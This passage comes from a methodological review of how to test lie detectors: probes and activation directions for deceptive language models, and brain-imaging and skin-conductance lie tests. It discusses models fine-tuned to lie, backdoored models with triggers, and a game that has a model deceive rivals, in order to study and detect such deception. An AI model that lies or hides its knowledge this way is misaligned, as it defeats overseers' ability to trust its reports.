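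They therefore trained two sets of control probes. For the first, they gave each token position a single random label, much as Hewitt and Liang's task does for each word. For the second, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, so that each position kept its success rate. On Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes averaged an AUROC of 0.836 over 25 tasks, compared with 0.615 for one random label per position and 0.552 for the shuffle within positions. Position therefore explains little of the probes' success. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the averages were 0.796, 0.599 and 0.532.

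The same recipe works for deception, with the scenario or the question in place of the position:

1. Divide the answers into groups that share the suspected confound, and check that most groups contain both lies and honest answers.
2. Shuffle the lie and honest labels within each group.
3. Retrain the probe, with the same settings and the same split into training and test data.
4. Subtract the control's AUROC from the real one, and repeat with new shuffles to see how much the difference varies.

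The training and test data should contain the same groups, since otherwise the control probe is tested only on groups it wasn't trained on. But closely related answers should all go in the same set. Mehrafarin and Konstas never split the activations from one question between training and testing. In a brain-imaging study, each participant could be a group, because some people lie more often than others.

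### A selective probe that does not detect lies

A probe can have high selectivity without tracking deception. If a model lies only when it plays a character, a probe that responds to role-play might score 0.95 at separating the model's lies from its honest answers. Retrained on fully shuffled labels, the probe might score 0.50, so its selectivity would be 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.50. But it would flag a character who tells the truth and miss a lie that the model told as itself.

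When all the role-play answers in a dataset are lies and all the others are honest, subtracting a probe's accuracy on random labels cannot show whether it detects lying or role-play, because random labels are unrelated to both. Shuffling the labels within each group does not help either. Every answer in a group has the same label, so shuffling changes nothing, and even a perfect lie detector would have a selectivity of zero. The experimenter needs different data, such as the role-play answers on which von Klinski and colleagues tested eight existing probes.

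This can happen with real probes. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) took probes trained to tell honest instructions from deceptive ones and tested them on replies that made no claim and so could not be lies. The probes still separated the two instructions.

High selectivity shows that a model's activations encode something that correlates with the labels, which may be a confound. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, says that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the target property, which is too strong a claim for deception. The survey also warns that probes can pick up features that merely correlate with their target, and recommends using them mainly to suggest hypotheses.

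Testing how well a classifier does from the text alone is also useful. *Excess Separability* (2026), which tests whether a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data, requires both a random-label control and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of questions. In the invented example, a classifier that looked for phrases such as "you are playing" would probably score about as well as the probe, so the experimenter would know that the probe might be detecting role-play.

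### Can selectivity rank probes wrongly?

Selectivity can also mislead when researchers use it to choose between probes. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) compared two ordinary probes with a method that has no separate classifier. This method places a trained sequence of vectors before the text so that the language model GPT-2 produces the part-of-speech label itself. The paper repeated the comparison on an untrained copy of GPT-2 with random weights. This copy has learned nothing about grammar, so a method that does well on it must be learning the task on its own.

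| Method | Trained GPT-2, real labels | Trained GPT-2, random labels | Selectivity | Untrained GPT-2, real labels | Untrained GPT-2, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 19.80 | 13.14% | 7.66% |
| Multilayer probe | 94.01% | 69.58% | 24.43 | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Logistic regression | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 | 38.84% | 35.76% |

The two checks place prompting at opposite ends of the ranking. Prompting has the lowest selectivity, which suggests it memorises best. But on the untrained model it barely beats always guessing the most common label (12.58%), which suggests it learns the least by itself.

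The last column helps to explain the conflict. All three methods did much worse on random labels when the activations came from the untrained model. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe, for instance on how easily a probe can identify the word from them. Low selectivity may therefore mean that the probe memorises well, or that the model's activations make memorising easy.

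This is a good reason not to rank different kinds of probe, or probes on different models, by selectivity alone. It is less of a problem when a linear probe is compared with its own control on the same activations, as in most deception research. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) had already described another proposal for comparing probes, which replaces control tasks with control functions that alter the activations and keep the real labels. More recently, Barez and colleagues recommend reporting random-label controls and comparing the results with probes trained on random representations.

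### Comparing a direction with random directions

Some directions are found with little or no fitting to labelled lies. A researcher might take the average activation over one set of texts, subtract the average over another set, and use the difference as a lie detector. Memorisation is then a minor worry, but an arbitrary direction might detect lies just as well. Barez and colleagues describe a model that developers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. A simple direction detected these cases with an AUROC above 0.99, but the researchers who found it thought many other directions would work too, because the activations with and without the trigger were so far apart.

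A random-direction baseline measures how easy it is to separate the two classes of answers. The researcher draws a vector with random entries, scales it to length 1, uses it to score every answer, and calculates the AUROC. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the AUROCs form the random range. A candidate direction's AUROC should be above that range.

The average of the random scores is uninformative because it is always close to 0.5. Reversing a direction turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A, and both versions are equally likely. The spread is informative, and it varies greatly between datasets. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared test prompts with ordinary user requests and found that random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer of six models. On a set of lies about knowledge, described below, the range reached 0.926. Researchers therefore need to calculate the range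 on the same answers they use to test the candidate.

A random direction can also keep some features of the candidate, which makes the baseline stricter. *SteerCheck* (2026), a study of directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, compares three versions. One points anywhere in the activation space. Another stays within the eight dimensions along which the activations vary most. The last starts from the matched pairs that produced the candidate, flips the sign of each pair's difference at random, and then averages:

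v = (1/n) × (ε₁d₁ + ε₂d₂ + … + εₙdₙ), where each ε is +1 or −1 with equal probability

Here d₁ is the difference between the two activations in the first pair, and so on. Flipping a sign is equivalent to swapping the two labels in a pair, so this method applies within-group label shuffling to directions. However, the resulting direction may still partly resemble the candidate.

Random directions are easy to confuse with random projections. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* compresses the activations into 64 random combinations and trains a new probe on them. That probe can still use much of the original information, so its score measures how much of the signal remains after compression and should not be used as a chance baseline.

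### Lies and honest denials in the same words

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, applied these baselines to lie detection. Their hardest dataset, Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report, is a companion to the Harm Pressure questions in Liars' Bench. The model reads a question about dangerous science and must say whether it knows the answer. It lies if it denies knowing an answer it has been shown to know.

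Llama 3.3 70B told 139 lies in this dataset and gave 2,000 honest answers. It denied knowledge in 125 of the lies (89.9%) but in only 135 of the honest answers (6.8%). A rule that flags every denial as a lie therefore has an AUROC of 0.916 (½ + ½ × (0.899 − 0.068)) without reading any activations.

To build directions from role-play, the researchers had the model answer 30 questions in each of 35 roles, kept the replies that a judging model rated as fully in character, and averaged the activations for each role. They then subtracted the average over honest roles from the average over deceptive roles to get a persona direction. The original version, from earlier research, uses eight deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. An extended version adds ten knowledge-related roles, including a "feigned novice" who hides what they know and an honest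 novice who does not know.

On the full dataset, the extended direction scored 0.912, below the top of the range for 1,000 random directions (0.926). The range is probably so wide because the replies are short and formulaic, so denials and claims to know form two tight groups that many random directions can separate. A direction built from the ten new roles alone apparently detected the wording of a denial, since it flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials but none of the honest claims to know.

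To hold the wording fixed, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," which left 78 lies and 112 honest denials for Llama. The original persona direction scored 0.715, the extended one 0.721 and the one from the new roles 0.712, all below the 0.733 reached by the best random directions.

Random directions are a fairly easy baseline for a persona direction to beat, because they have nothing to do with role-play. To test whether any contrast between characters would rank lies well, the researchers drew 35 unrelated roles at random from a published list of 274, processed them in the same way, and divided them at random into groups of the same sizes as the real ones, 99 times over. The table compares the extended direction with the resulting random persona directions.

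| Test on Llama | Extended persona direction | Median random persona direction | Top of random persona range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over five Liars' Bench datasets | 0.899 | 0.609 | 0.814 |
| Separate set of Llama's lies | 0.977 | 0.804 | 0.955 |
| Knowledge Report, all answers | 0.912 | 0.648 | 0.938 |

On the separate set of lies, half of the arbitrary role contrasts had an AUROC of at least 0.804, so a new persona direction that scored 0.85 there would be unremarkable. The extended direction passes on that set and on the five-dataset average, but fails on Knowledge Report. The researchers also could not show that their ten new roles were better than randomly chosen ones. Adding the ten roles raised the five-dataset average by 0.101, but adding random roles to random contrasts often raised it as much, and the top of the range for those random gains was 0.253.

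A direction that beats random roles may still track something other than deception. Another direction contrasted flatterers and yes-men with critics and sceptics, and used none of the roles designed to be deceptive. On the datasets other than Knowledge Report, it ranked lies better than the extended direction did (0.936 against 0.917). Flatterers may well be dishonest, but a general eagerness to please could also produce this result.

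### Where the knowledge direction succeeds and fails

When a lie and an honest denial use the same words, they differ in what the model knows. Al Zami and colleagues therefore built a direction for knowledge. They used 60 general questions that the model can answer and 60 questions about unrecorded details of real places, which nobody can answer. After every question they inserted the same denial as if the model had written it, so the denial was false only after the answerable questions. They then subtracted the average activation for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones.

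The next table compares this direction with the persona directions on all four models, using replies with matching wording. For Gemma, only the opening sentence matches.

| Model | Lies / honest denials | Original persona | New roles only | Extended persona | Knowledge | Top of random range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 / 112 | 0.715 | 0.712 | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 494 / 729 | 0.784 | 0.647 | 0.760 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
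| Qwen 2.5 72B | 435 / 128 | 0.504 | 0.550 | 0.518 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34 / 85 | 0.484 | 0.530 | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

Nine of the twelve persona results are inside the random range, and two are within 0.01 of its upper edge. Only the original direction on Mistral is clearly above it. The knowledge direction succeeds on Llama and Mistral, narrowly succeeds on Qwen, and fails on Gemma. Gemma's 34 lies are too few to be conclusive, but on a slightly larger set of its denials, the direction ranked honest denials above lies (0.378).

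Results on models fine-tuned to lie are also inconsistent. One kind of fine-tuned model has information about the user's gender but denies having it. The knowledge direction detected these lies on Llama, where it scored 0.861 and the range for random directions reached 0.824, but not on Mistral, where it scored 0.440 and the random range reached 0.765. Other models were fine-tuned to lie whenever a trigger appeared. The direction scored 0.943 on a Llama version of these, but it also scored 0.937 when the original Llama read the same transcripts. The trigger was visible in the text, so the high score was not evidence that the direction had detected anything about the lying model's internal state.

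Even where the direction succeeded, it may have responded to some difference between the questions, because the matching replies answer different ones. The direction beat 1,000 others built from other balanced splits of the 120 questions, so it is unlikely that the template and the inserted denial alone explain the result on Llama. However, an ordinary instruction-pair probe from the same layer did about as well (0.779 against 0.793).

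The knowledge direction is also not meant to be specific to lying. It scored 0.865 on the full Knowledge Report dataset, but 0.349 once the researchers removed the part that followed the wording of denials. Most honest answers in that dataset are truthful claims to know, and a signal of knowledge should appear in those as well as in the lies.

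## Matched comparison tasks in brain imaging

Most brain-imaging studies of lying subtract activity during honest answers from activity during lies. Meier, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions*, pooled 45 studies and found seven clusters of greater activity in the deceptive conditions, in the insula, supramarginal gyrus and medial frontal gyrus on both sides of the brain and in the left superior frontal gyrus. This agreement across studies makes it unlikely that the difference comes from one laboratory's methods, but it doesn't identify the cause. An earlier meta-analysis linked 10 of its 13 deception-related regions to working memory, inhibition or task switching, all of which a liar probably needs more than an honest person does.

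The pool is also rather mixed. In more than half of the studies, participants lied because the experimenter told them to, and in one they only evaluated lies told by others. A few studies made closer comparisons. One from 2008 measured the difference between lying and telling the truth, then subtracted the difference between defying and complying:

(lie − truth) − (defy − comply)

If lying feels like a kind of defiance, activity caused by defiance appears in both brackets and cancels out, provided it is equally strong in each. The researchers still found 11 peaks of activity. The second bracket determines what such an experiment can rule out, and lie-detection researchers have tried several versions of it.

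### The same statements, answered truthfully and falsely

In the differentiation-of-deception paradigm, participants answer some questions deceptively and others honestly, and the experimenter tries to keep everything else the same. *Does the inferior frontal sulcus play a functional role in deception?* describes a well-controlled version, the Sheffield lie test. Participants first report which of 72 everyday actions, such as buying a newspaper, they have performed that day. They then answer yes or no to 36 statements about these actions, each shown twice. They answer truthfully or lie depending on the colour of the answer labels, and the meaning of the colours varies between participants. Since each statement gets one truthful and one deceptive answer, its topic, its wording and the participant's familiarity with the action cannot explain a difference between the two sets of answers.

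The matched conditions still differ in the instruction to lie and in the work of reversing an answer. A participant might just swap the two buttons without thinking about lying. *A Repeated Lie Becomes a Truth?* (2012) describes a precaution against this. In one block of trials, participants identified themselves honestly, and in another they pretended to be someone else by pressing "other" for their own details and "self" for another person's. The researchers mixed in the words SELF and OTHER, for which the matching button was correct in both blocks. Anyone who simply swapped the buttons would get these trials wrong.

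Early studies with the paradigm measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly, and found larger responses to questions answered deceptively. One objection is that a person who lies on command isn't deceiving anyone. Furedy, Gigliotti and Ben-Shakhar (1994), in *Electrodermal differentiation of deception*, tested part of this objection by varying how freely participants could choose which questions to lie about. If choice mattered, the gap between responses to lies and honest answers should have been wider with free choice. It was slightly narrower, but the difference was not significant.

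With 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Choosing which questions to lie about is also different from choosing whether to lie at all. Furedy and colleagues thought the effect itself was reliable because it had appeared under many conditions, but they described its mechanisms as "far from being well understood".

### A test that detects recognition

In the concealed information test, the examiner asks suspects about details that only the culprit should know, rather than whether they committed the crime (Ben-Shakhar, 2012, *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*). For example, a multiple-choice question might ask whether the stolen item was a gold watch or a diamond ring. People respond more strongly to items that are significant to them, so the culprit should respond most to the correct item, while an innocent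 suspect has no reason to respond to one item more than another.

This lets the examiner calculate the false-alarm rate in advance. Suppose there are six questions with five items each, and an innocent suspect is equally likely to respond most strongly to any item. The chance that the correct item draws the strongest response in all six questions is (1/5)⁶, or 1 in 15,625. If the examiner requires at least four of the six, the chance rises to 1.7%.

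The test works well in the laboratory. A meta-analysis of 80 skin conductance studies with 5,198 participants found an average effect size of 1.55, meaning that the two groups' averages were 1.55 standard deviations apart. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC is about 0.86. In two studies of real Israeli police cases, the test produced few false alarms (2% and 5%) but missed 42% and 20% of guilty suspects. Ben-Shakhar points out that the police asked only about two questions per case, fewer than recommended.

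However, the test detects recognition rather than lying. Furedy and Ben-Shakhar (1991), in *The Roles of Deception, Intention to Deceive, and Motivation to Avoid Detection*, had participants answer "no", answer "yes", or stay silent. For the relevant item, "no" was a lie and "yes" was the truth. Skin conductance identified the relevant item more often than chance in all three conditions. Lying strengthened the response, and the researchers concluded that deception may help detection but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

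Innocent people who know the details of a crime provide an even better comparison. In two experiments that Ben-Shakhar reviews, these informed innocents were indistinguishable from guilty participants when the test came immediately after a mock crime. Other researchers reworded the questions from "Was Mr. X killed with a gun?" to "Did you kill Mr. X with a gun?" Both groups recognise the weapon, but when they answer no to the reworded question, only the guilty are lying, so a signal of lying should separate them. In one experiment, the rewording lowered the false-alarm rate among informed innocents, but only to 50%. In a later experiment, it made no difference.

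It is less clear whether brain scans have the same weakness. Hakun, Seelig and colleagues (2008), in *fMRI investigation of the cognitive structure of the Concealed Information Test*, found frontal and parietal activity resembling the "lie" pattern from their earlier studies. The activity did not change when participants only looked at the target item instead of lying about it. But the study scanned three people, too few to settle the matter, and *Manipulating item proportion and deception* (2015) reports that lying was crucial for the fMRI effect, though not for skin conductance. Even if the later result is right, the brain effect may not be specific to deception, because that paper attributes it to suppressing a response, which people sometimes have to do when they are honest too.

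### Two games with the same payoffs

In these older designs, participants rarely choose to lie for personal gain. Lee and colleagues studied lies told for money and built a second task to separate lying from selfishness.

Both tasks are signalling games, in which one player has information that the other needs. The participant sees two ways of dividing money with another player. Option A might give the participant $10 and the other player $7, while option B does the reverse. The other player cannot see the amounts and chooses an option after receiving a message from the participant. In the deception game, the participant sends one of two factual claims, such as "Option A will earn you more money than B". In the control game, the participant only states a preference, such as "I prefer that you choose option A".

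In the deception game, the selfish message is always a lie and the generous message is always true. The control game has the same players, amounts and choices, but the selfish message doesn't misstate a fact, since a participant who wants the $10 presumably does prefer option A.

The researchers told participants that the other player usually follows the suggestion (78% of the time in previous studies), and paid them for one randomly chosen round of each game on that basis. Participants sent the selfish message in 54.6% of rounds when it was a lie and 61.9% when it was only a preference. Many people apparently dislike lying in addition to any dislike of being selfish. How often participants lied did not correlate significantly with how often they were selfish in the control game (correlation 0.28).

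The researchers scanned 40 people and excluded seven who made nearly the same choice in every round of at least one game, because their behaviour had too little variation to predict. They trained a neural predictor on 32 of the remaining 33 people and tested it on the one left out, repeating this until each person had been left out once. They then used the predictor to answer three questions.

The most basic test was whether the predictor could detect lies in the deception game. Each participant had one average brain image for lies and one for honest messages, and the predictor correctly distinguished the two for 26 of the 33 participants (78.8%). Individual choices were much harder to classify, because a single brain image is noisy. The AUROC for these was 0.566, which is low but significantly better than guessing.

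Lee and colleagues then tested discriminant validity by applying the same predictor to the control game, where a signal specific to deception should not predict choices. The predictor distinguished selfish from generous choices for 69.7% of participants, with an AUROC of 0.554 on single choices. Neither figure differed significantly from its counterpart in the deception game. With only 33 participants, this does not prove that the predictor was equally good at both tasks. But its scores correlated significantly with selfishness in the control game, so at least part of what it detects is unrelated to lying.

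The last test mixed lies from the deception game with selfish messages from the control game. This was the hardest comparison because both kinds of choice were selfish and only one was a lie. The original predictor did no better than chance.

The hard test matters most once researchers try to repair the predictor. If a repaired predictor no longer responds to selfish choices in the control game, it may have become more specific, or the experiment may have been too small or noisy to detect the remaining response. The lack of a significant correlation is therefore only weak evidence that no correlation exists. A specific predictor has to succeed on the hard test, and noise makes success less likely, so a good score there is positive evidence of specificity.

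### Removing what the two games share

Lee and colleagues call their repair dual-goal tuning. The predictor must detect lies while performing at chance on the control game.

The method starts with the control game. For each voxel, the researchers calculate the covariance between its activity and the participants' choices. The covariance is positive if the voxel tends to be more active during selfish choices, negative if it tends to be less active, and zero if there is no linear relationship. Together, these numbers form a vector C with one entry per voxel. The predictor's weights form another vector, b. The covariance between the predictor's scores and selfish choices is then proportional to the dot product of the two:

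b · C = b₁C₁ + b₂C₂ + … + bₙCₙ

If this sum is positive, the predictor tends to give selfish choices higher scores than generous ones. To bring it to zero, the researchers subtract from b its component along C:

b′ = b − k × [(b · C) / (C · C)] × C

With k = 1, the new weights have a dot product of zero with C. But a C estimated from one group of people will not fit a new person perfectly, so the researchers tune k until the correlation with selfishness disappears in participants left out of training.

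An example with two voxels shows how this works. Let b = (3, 1) and C = (1, 1), so that both voxels respond equally to selfishness. Then b · C = 4 and C · C = 2, and with k = 1 the method subtracts 2 × (1, 1):

b′ = (3, 1) − (2, 2) = (1, −1)

The new score is the first voxel's activity minus the second's. Selfishness raises both equally, so it no longer affects the score.

Whether the new weights still detect lies depends on how the voxels respond in the deception game. If their covariances with lying are (4, 1), the dot product with b′ is 4 − 1 = 3, so lies still tend to score higher than honest messages. If the covariances are (2, 2), the dot product is 2 − 2 = 0, and lies and honest messages have the same average score. In that case, lying affects the two voxels in the same proportions as selfishness does, so no choice of weights could detect one and ignore the other.

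A result of zero would not prove that the brain has no process specific to deception, because such a process might activate the same voxels in the same proportions as selfishness does. A linear predictor could not then separate the two.

### How well the correction worked

The table shows the results for single choices.

| Comparison | Original predictor | After dual-goal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Lies and honest messages, deception game | AUROC 0.566 | AUROC 0.560 |
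| Selfish and generous choices, control game | correlation 0.084 | correlation −0.007 |
| Lies and selfish honest choices | no better than chance | AUROC 0.533 |

The correction removed nearly all of the predictor's response to selfishness but barely reduced its performance in the deception game. It also raised performance on the hard test above chance (P = 0.018). The original predictor therefore seems to have mixed a signal shared by both games with one that the control game does not evoke.

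Three other methods did worse. The simplest was to delete the voxels that correlated with selfish choices. Deleting only those with a significant correlation had little effect, and deleting more reduced the confound largely by sacrificing accuracy. The two-voxel example shows why, since both voxels respond to selfishness and this method would discard them even when the difference between them reveals lying.

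Another method relabelled every message in the control game as "truth" and retrained the predictor to separate lies from everything else. A predictor trained this way can still score selfish honest messages above generous ones, even if it places most of both on the right side of the boundary. The remaining method paired the choices in the two games and used regression to remove the control-game behaviour from the deception data. Both methods reduced the confound only by lowering accuracy. None of the three beat chance on the hard test, and dual-goal tuning did significantly better than each of them.

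Lee and colleagues also searched the brain region by region, training a separate predictor on each sphere of 33 voxels. Of the regions that predicted lies, 18% also predicted selfish choices at the usual significance threshold, and 88% did at a very lenient one. After correction, the left occipital pole, part of the visual system, no longer predicted lies significantly, but the superior frontal gyrus and the upper part of the anterior cingulate cortex still did. Both had appeared in earlier research on deception, though only stimulation and lesion studies can show whether a region helps to produce lies.

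The researchers suggest that the occipital signal came entirely from the confound. But this conclusion rests on a null result, and a weak deception signal could have remained without reaching significance. The regions that still showed a significant signal provide stronger evidence.

### What the corrected predictor might still be measuring

An AUROC of 0.533 is far too low for judging individual statements, but the aim here is to check whether any signal remains. The result comes from 33 young adults and needs repeating in a larger group.

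The control game removes the signal of selfishness, and it should also remove any linear signal that both games produce when players weigh their own gain against another person's or predict what the other player will do. But it cannot remove signals of processes that occur only when a message can be true or false. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that some regions may be active because participants have to work out which message is true. Sending a lie may also take more self-control than sending a selfish preference, and a signal of that extra effort would remain after the correction and could pass the hard test.

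A predictor could also pass the hard test without detecting lies, because the test's two kinds of choice come from different games. It would only have to give higher scores to everything in the deception game. To check for this, researchers can compare honest messages in the deception game with generous messages in the control game. Neither kind of message is dishonest or selfish, so a predictor specific to deception should score them alike.

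More control tasks could remove more confounds. For example, a demanding but honest task would supply a second vector of covariances, and the weights would need a dot product of zero with both vectors. In the two-voxel example, a second correction would usually leave only weights of zero. A brain image has many thousands of voxels, so it allows many more corrections, but every vector has to be estimated from noisy data, and each correction may also remove some of the deception signal.

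The design also lacks generous lies. It includes selfish lies, selfish honest choices and generous honest choices, so a predictor that responded only to lies told for personal gain could pass every test that Lee and colleagues ran.

### Lies told for someone else

*Neural Representation in mPFC Reveals Hidden Selfish Motivation in White Lies* (Kim and Kim, 2021) varied who benefits from a lie. Participants saw two groups of dots and had to report which side had more. In some rounds they could earn points by giving the wrong answer, and the points would shorten an unpleasant noise for themselves, for another participant, or for both. The researchers first adjusted the display time for each participant until that person could answer ten rounds in a row correctly, so that wrong answers in the main task would probably be deliberate.

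The 36 participants included in the analysis lied less when only the other person benefited. In a simple comparison of brain activity, no voxel reliably distinguished chances to lie for oneself from chances to lie for another. A classifier trained on the medial prefrontal cortex, which is involved in valuing outcomes, distinguished the two with 98.61% accuracy, or 71 of 72 images. That figure is probably too high a measure of the classifier's performance. The researchers averaged eight versions of the classifier, each trained on most of the same 72 images, so the accuracy largely reflects how well it fits its training data.

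Kim and Kim then applied the classifier to rounds in which both people would benefit. It classified 17 participants as resembling the selfish condition and 19 the altruistic one, although the two groups lied about equally often. If the classifier is right, the same lie can involve different brain activity depending on the motive, and a predictor trained only on selfish lies might detect the motive. However, the images compared rounds with and without points on offer, whether or not the participant lied, so they show responses to an opportunity to lie. The study also did not test whether a predictor of selfish lies detects altruistic ones.

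*Contribution of self- and other-regarding motives to (dis)honesty* (2020) describes a statistical alternative. The researchers compared lies with honest messages while controlling for the amount of reward, and estimated the effects of the benefit to oneself and to the other person separately. They still found differences in the medial prefrontal cortex, the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the insula on both sides. This adjustment accounts for how much money is at stake, but it might not remove a selfish motive that is equally strong for small and large sums.

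### Honest people who cheat and cheaters who are honest

If most people find honesty easier, lying will usually involve overriding a habit, but habitual cheaters may need more effort to be honest. In *Different Neural Mechanisms Underlie Non-habitual Honesty and Non-habitual Cheating*, Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2021) used this difference to separate lying from self-control.

The researchers showed 40 participants pairs of pictures and told them that each pair contained three differences. Participants earned money for saying that they had found all three and usually did not have to point them out. Half of the ordinary pairs had only one or two differences, so any claim to have found three was false. On average, participants cheated on 26% of these pairs, but some cheated only once or twice and others almost every time.

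The team's earlier work found that the inferior frontal gyrus, an area associated with self-control, helped honest people cheat and cheaters be honest. Average activity there was the same in both cases, so a lie detector based on it would tend to flag a habitual cheater's honest answers. In keeping with this, *Lie Detection Using fNIRS Monitoring of Inhibition-Related Brain Regions* (2018) reports that signals from areas involved in inhibition, measured as blood oxygen with near-infrared light, identified infrequent liars but not frequent ones.

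Speer and colleagues then looked at the pattern of activity across the voxels of the inferior frontal gyrus. For the more honest half of the participants, they subtracted the image for honest decisions from the image for cheating. For the other half they did the reverse, so that every image showed a departure from habit. A classifier distinguished honest people cheating from cheaters being honest with 78% accuracy. The pattern of activity in this area may therefore contain information about which habit a person is overriding, even though the average activity does not. They note that this need not be information about dishonesty, since cheaters may have to suppress a desire for money while honest people suppress a wish to think well of themselves.

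Two further checks make the 78% harder to interpret. When the researchers used the same subtraction for everyone, the classifier could not distinguish cheaters from honest people. When they assigned the two subtractions at random, it could not identify which one they had used. They take these failures to rule out general differences between the groups and differences between the subtractions as simpler explanations.

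But reversing a subtraction only changes the sign of every number in the image. If cheating affects the area in both groups in the same way, the classifier should have done about as well with random assignment as in the main analysis. If cheating affects the groups differently, the classifier should have had some success in the check with a single subtraction. With 40 participants, either check could have missed a real effect, and the main result could also be partly due to chance.

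### Believing that a lie can be detected

A signal that appears during lying might track fear of being caught. Sip, Carmel and colleagues (2013), in *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow*, varied the risk of being caught during an interrogation. Participants searched two rooms, each containing earphones and a memory stick, and "stole" one object. They could keep it if the interrogator did not work out that they had taken it. During the scan they wore a fake lie detector, and the researchers told them when it was on or off.

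This gives four conditions, with true or false answers and the detector on or off. A signal of lying should separate true from false answers in both halves of the interrogation. If the signal depends on fear of detection, the gap should shrink or vanish when the detector is off. In the notation of the defiance experiment, the second comparison is:

(lie − truth, detector on) − (lie − truth, detector off)

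In the 17 participants analysed, the right amygdala, right inferior frontal gyrus and left posterior cingulate cortex were more active during false answers, and this difference did not change significantly with whether participants thought the detector was on. The right hippocampal region and left temporal pole were more active during false answers only when participants thought the detector was on. When they thought it was off, the difference reversed in the temporal pole.

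The amygdala and the other two regions are better candidates for a signal of lying than the two whose response depended on the detector. But the evidence is limited, because the researchers did not correct the significance threshold for the many comparisons across the brain, and 17 people are too few to show that the detector had no effect. An interrogation may also be frightening enough to activate these regions even with the detector off. The false answers also always concerned the stolen object, which probably stood out even though searching both rooms had made everyone familiar with all the objects.

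*Reputation risk during dishonest social decision-making modulates anterior insular and cingulate cortex* (2023) compared spontaneous lies told with and without a risk to the liar's reputation. Lying activated several areas, including the anterior cingulate cortex and both anterior insulae. In most of them, activity seemed to rise mainly when lying carried that risk, and only the right caudate appeared to respond to lies regardless of it. But the interaction between lying and reputation risk was significant only in part of the left anterior insula, so the data cannot show whether the other areas respond to lying itself or to the risk.

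## Separating deception from its companions in language models

Lee and colleagues could distinguish lying from selfishness because their control game contained selfish messages that were not lies. Language model researchers can write thousands of such cases and use them to both train and test a probe.

### Labels that always agree

Suppose that in a probe's training data every true statement follows the user's instructions and every false one breaks them. Labeling the examples by truth then gives the same labels as labeling them by obedience. Logistic regression uses only the activations and the labels, so it learns the same weights whichever property the experimenter meant to detect. A high score on held-out examples does not show which property the probe detects, because truth and obedience coincide there too.

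Only examples in which the properties disagree can show which one the probe tracks. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created such examples by fine-tuning models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. A probe trained only on Alice prompts might track either the correct answer or the model's upcoming output, because the two usually match on those prompts. On Bob prompts, probes in the middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, but probes in later layers were less predictable.

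### A game with an ally and a rival

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Dylan Jayabahu analyses the ambiguity with a game. The system prompt tells the model a secret bit (0 or 1). A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for the bit. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a single letter, and each prompt sets a new code for the letters, so no letter has a fixed meaning.

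Jayabahu records four labels for every trial. The table shows the labels when the secret bit is 1 and the code is L for 0 and K for 1.

| Label | What it records | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Action | The answer the task prescribes | 1 | 0 |
| Token | Whether the prescribed letter comes first (0) or second (1) in the alphabet | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Emitted | The answer the model actually gives | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

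The true answer and the prescribed answer are the same on every ally trial and opposite on every rival trial. A probe trained only on ally trials could therefore be detecting either one. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels "perfect aliasing". The code that assigns letters to answers changes, which prevents a similar overlap between the prescribed answer and its letter.

### Why the two AUROCs add up to one

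On rival trials, the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer always sum to 1. To see why, take any two rival trials, one with a true bit of 1 and one with a true bit of 0. The AUROC for truth is the share of such pairs in which the bit-1 trial has the higher score, counting ties as half. The AUROC for the prescribed answer uses the same pairs, but now the bit-0 trial should have the higher score, because 1 is the answer that the task prescribes there. Every pair that counts for one AUROC counts against the other, and a tie adds half to each, so:

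AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth

For example, suppose the two trials with a true bit of 1 score 0.2 and 0.4, and the two with a true bit of 0 score 0.7 and 0.3. Pairing each bit-1 trial with each bit-0 trial gives four pairs. The bit-1 trial scores higher in only one of them (0.4 against 0.3), so the AUROC for truth is 0.25. The bit-0 trial scores higher in the other three, so the AUROC for the prescribed answer is 0.75.

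This result follows from the labels alone, so it holds for any model. A truth probe with an AUROC of 0.01 on a deceptive model is also a prescribed-answer probe with an AUROC of 0.99, and nothing in its training data favors the first description over the second. Researchers who overlook this may conclude from a score far below 0.5 that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

The result does not predict whether a particular probe will score above or below 0.5. Two of the models that Jayabahu trained learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the secret bit was. Probes trained on their ally trials still tracked the truth on rival trials, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. The two models answered falsely on 46.5% and 53.5% of rival trials, which looks like partial deception but only reflects how often the bit differed from their fixed answer, so Jayabahu recommends reporting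 the deception rate separately for each value of the true bit.

### Training on both kinds of trial

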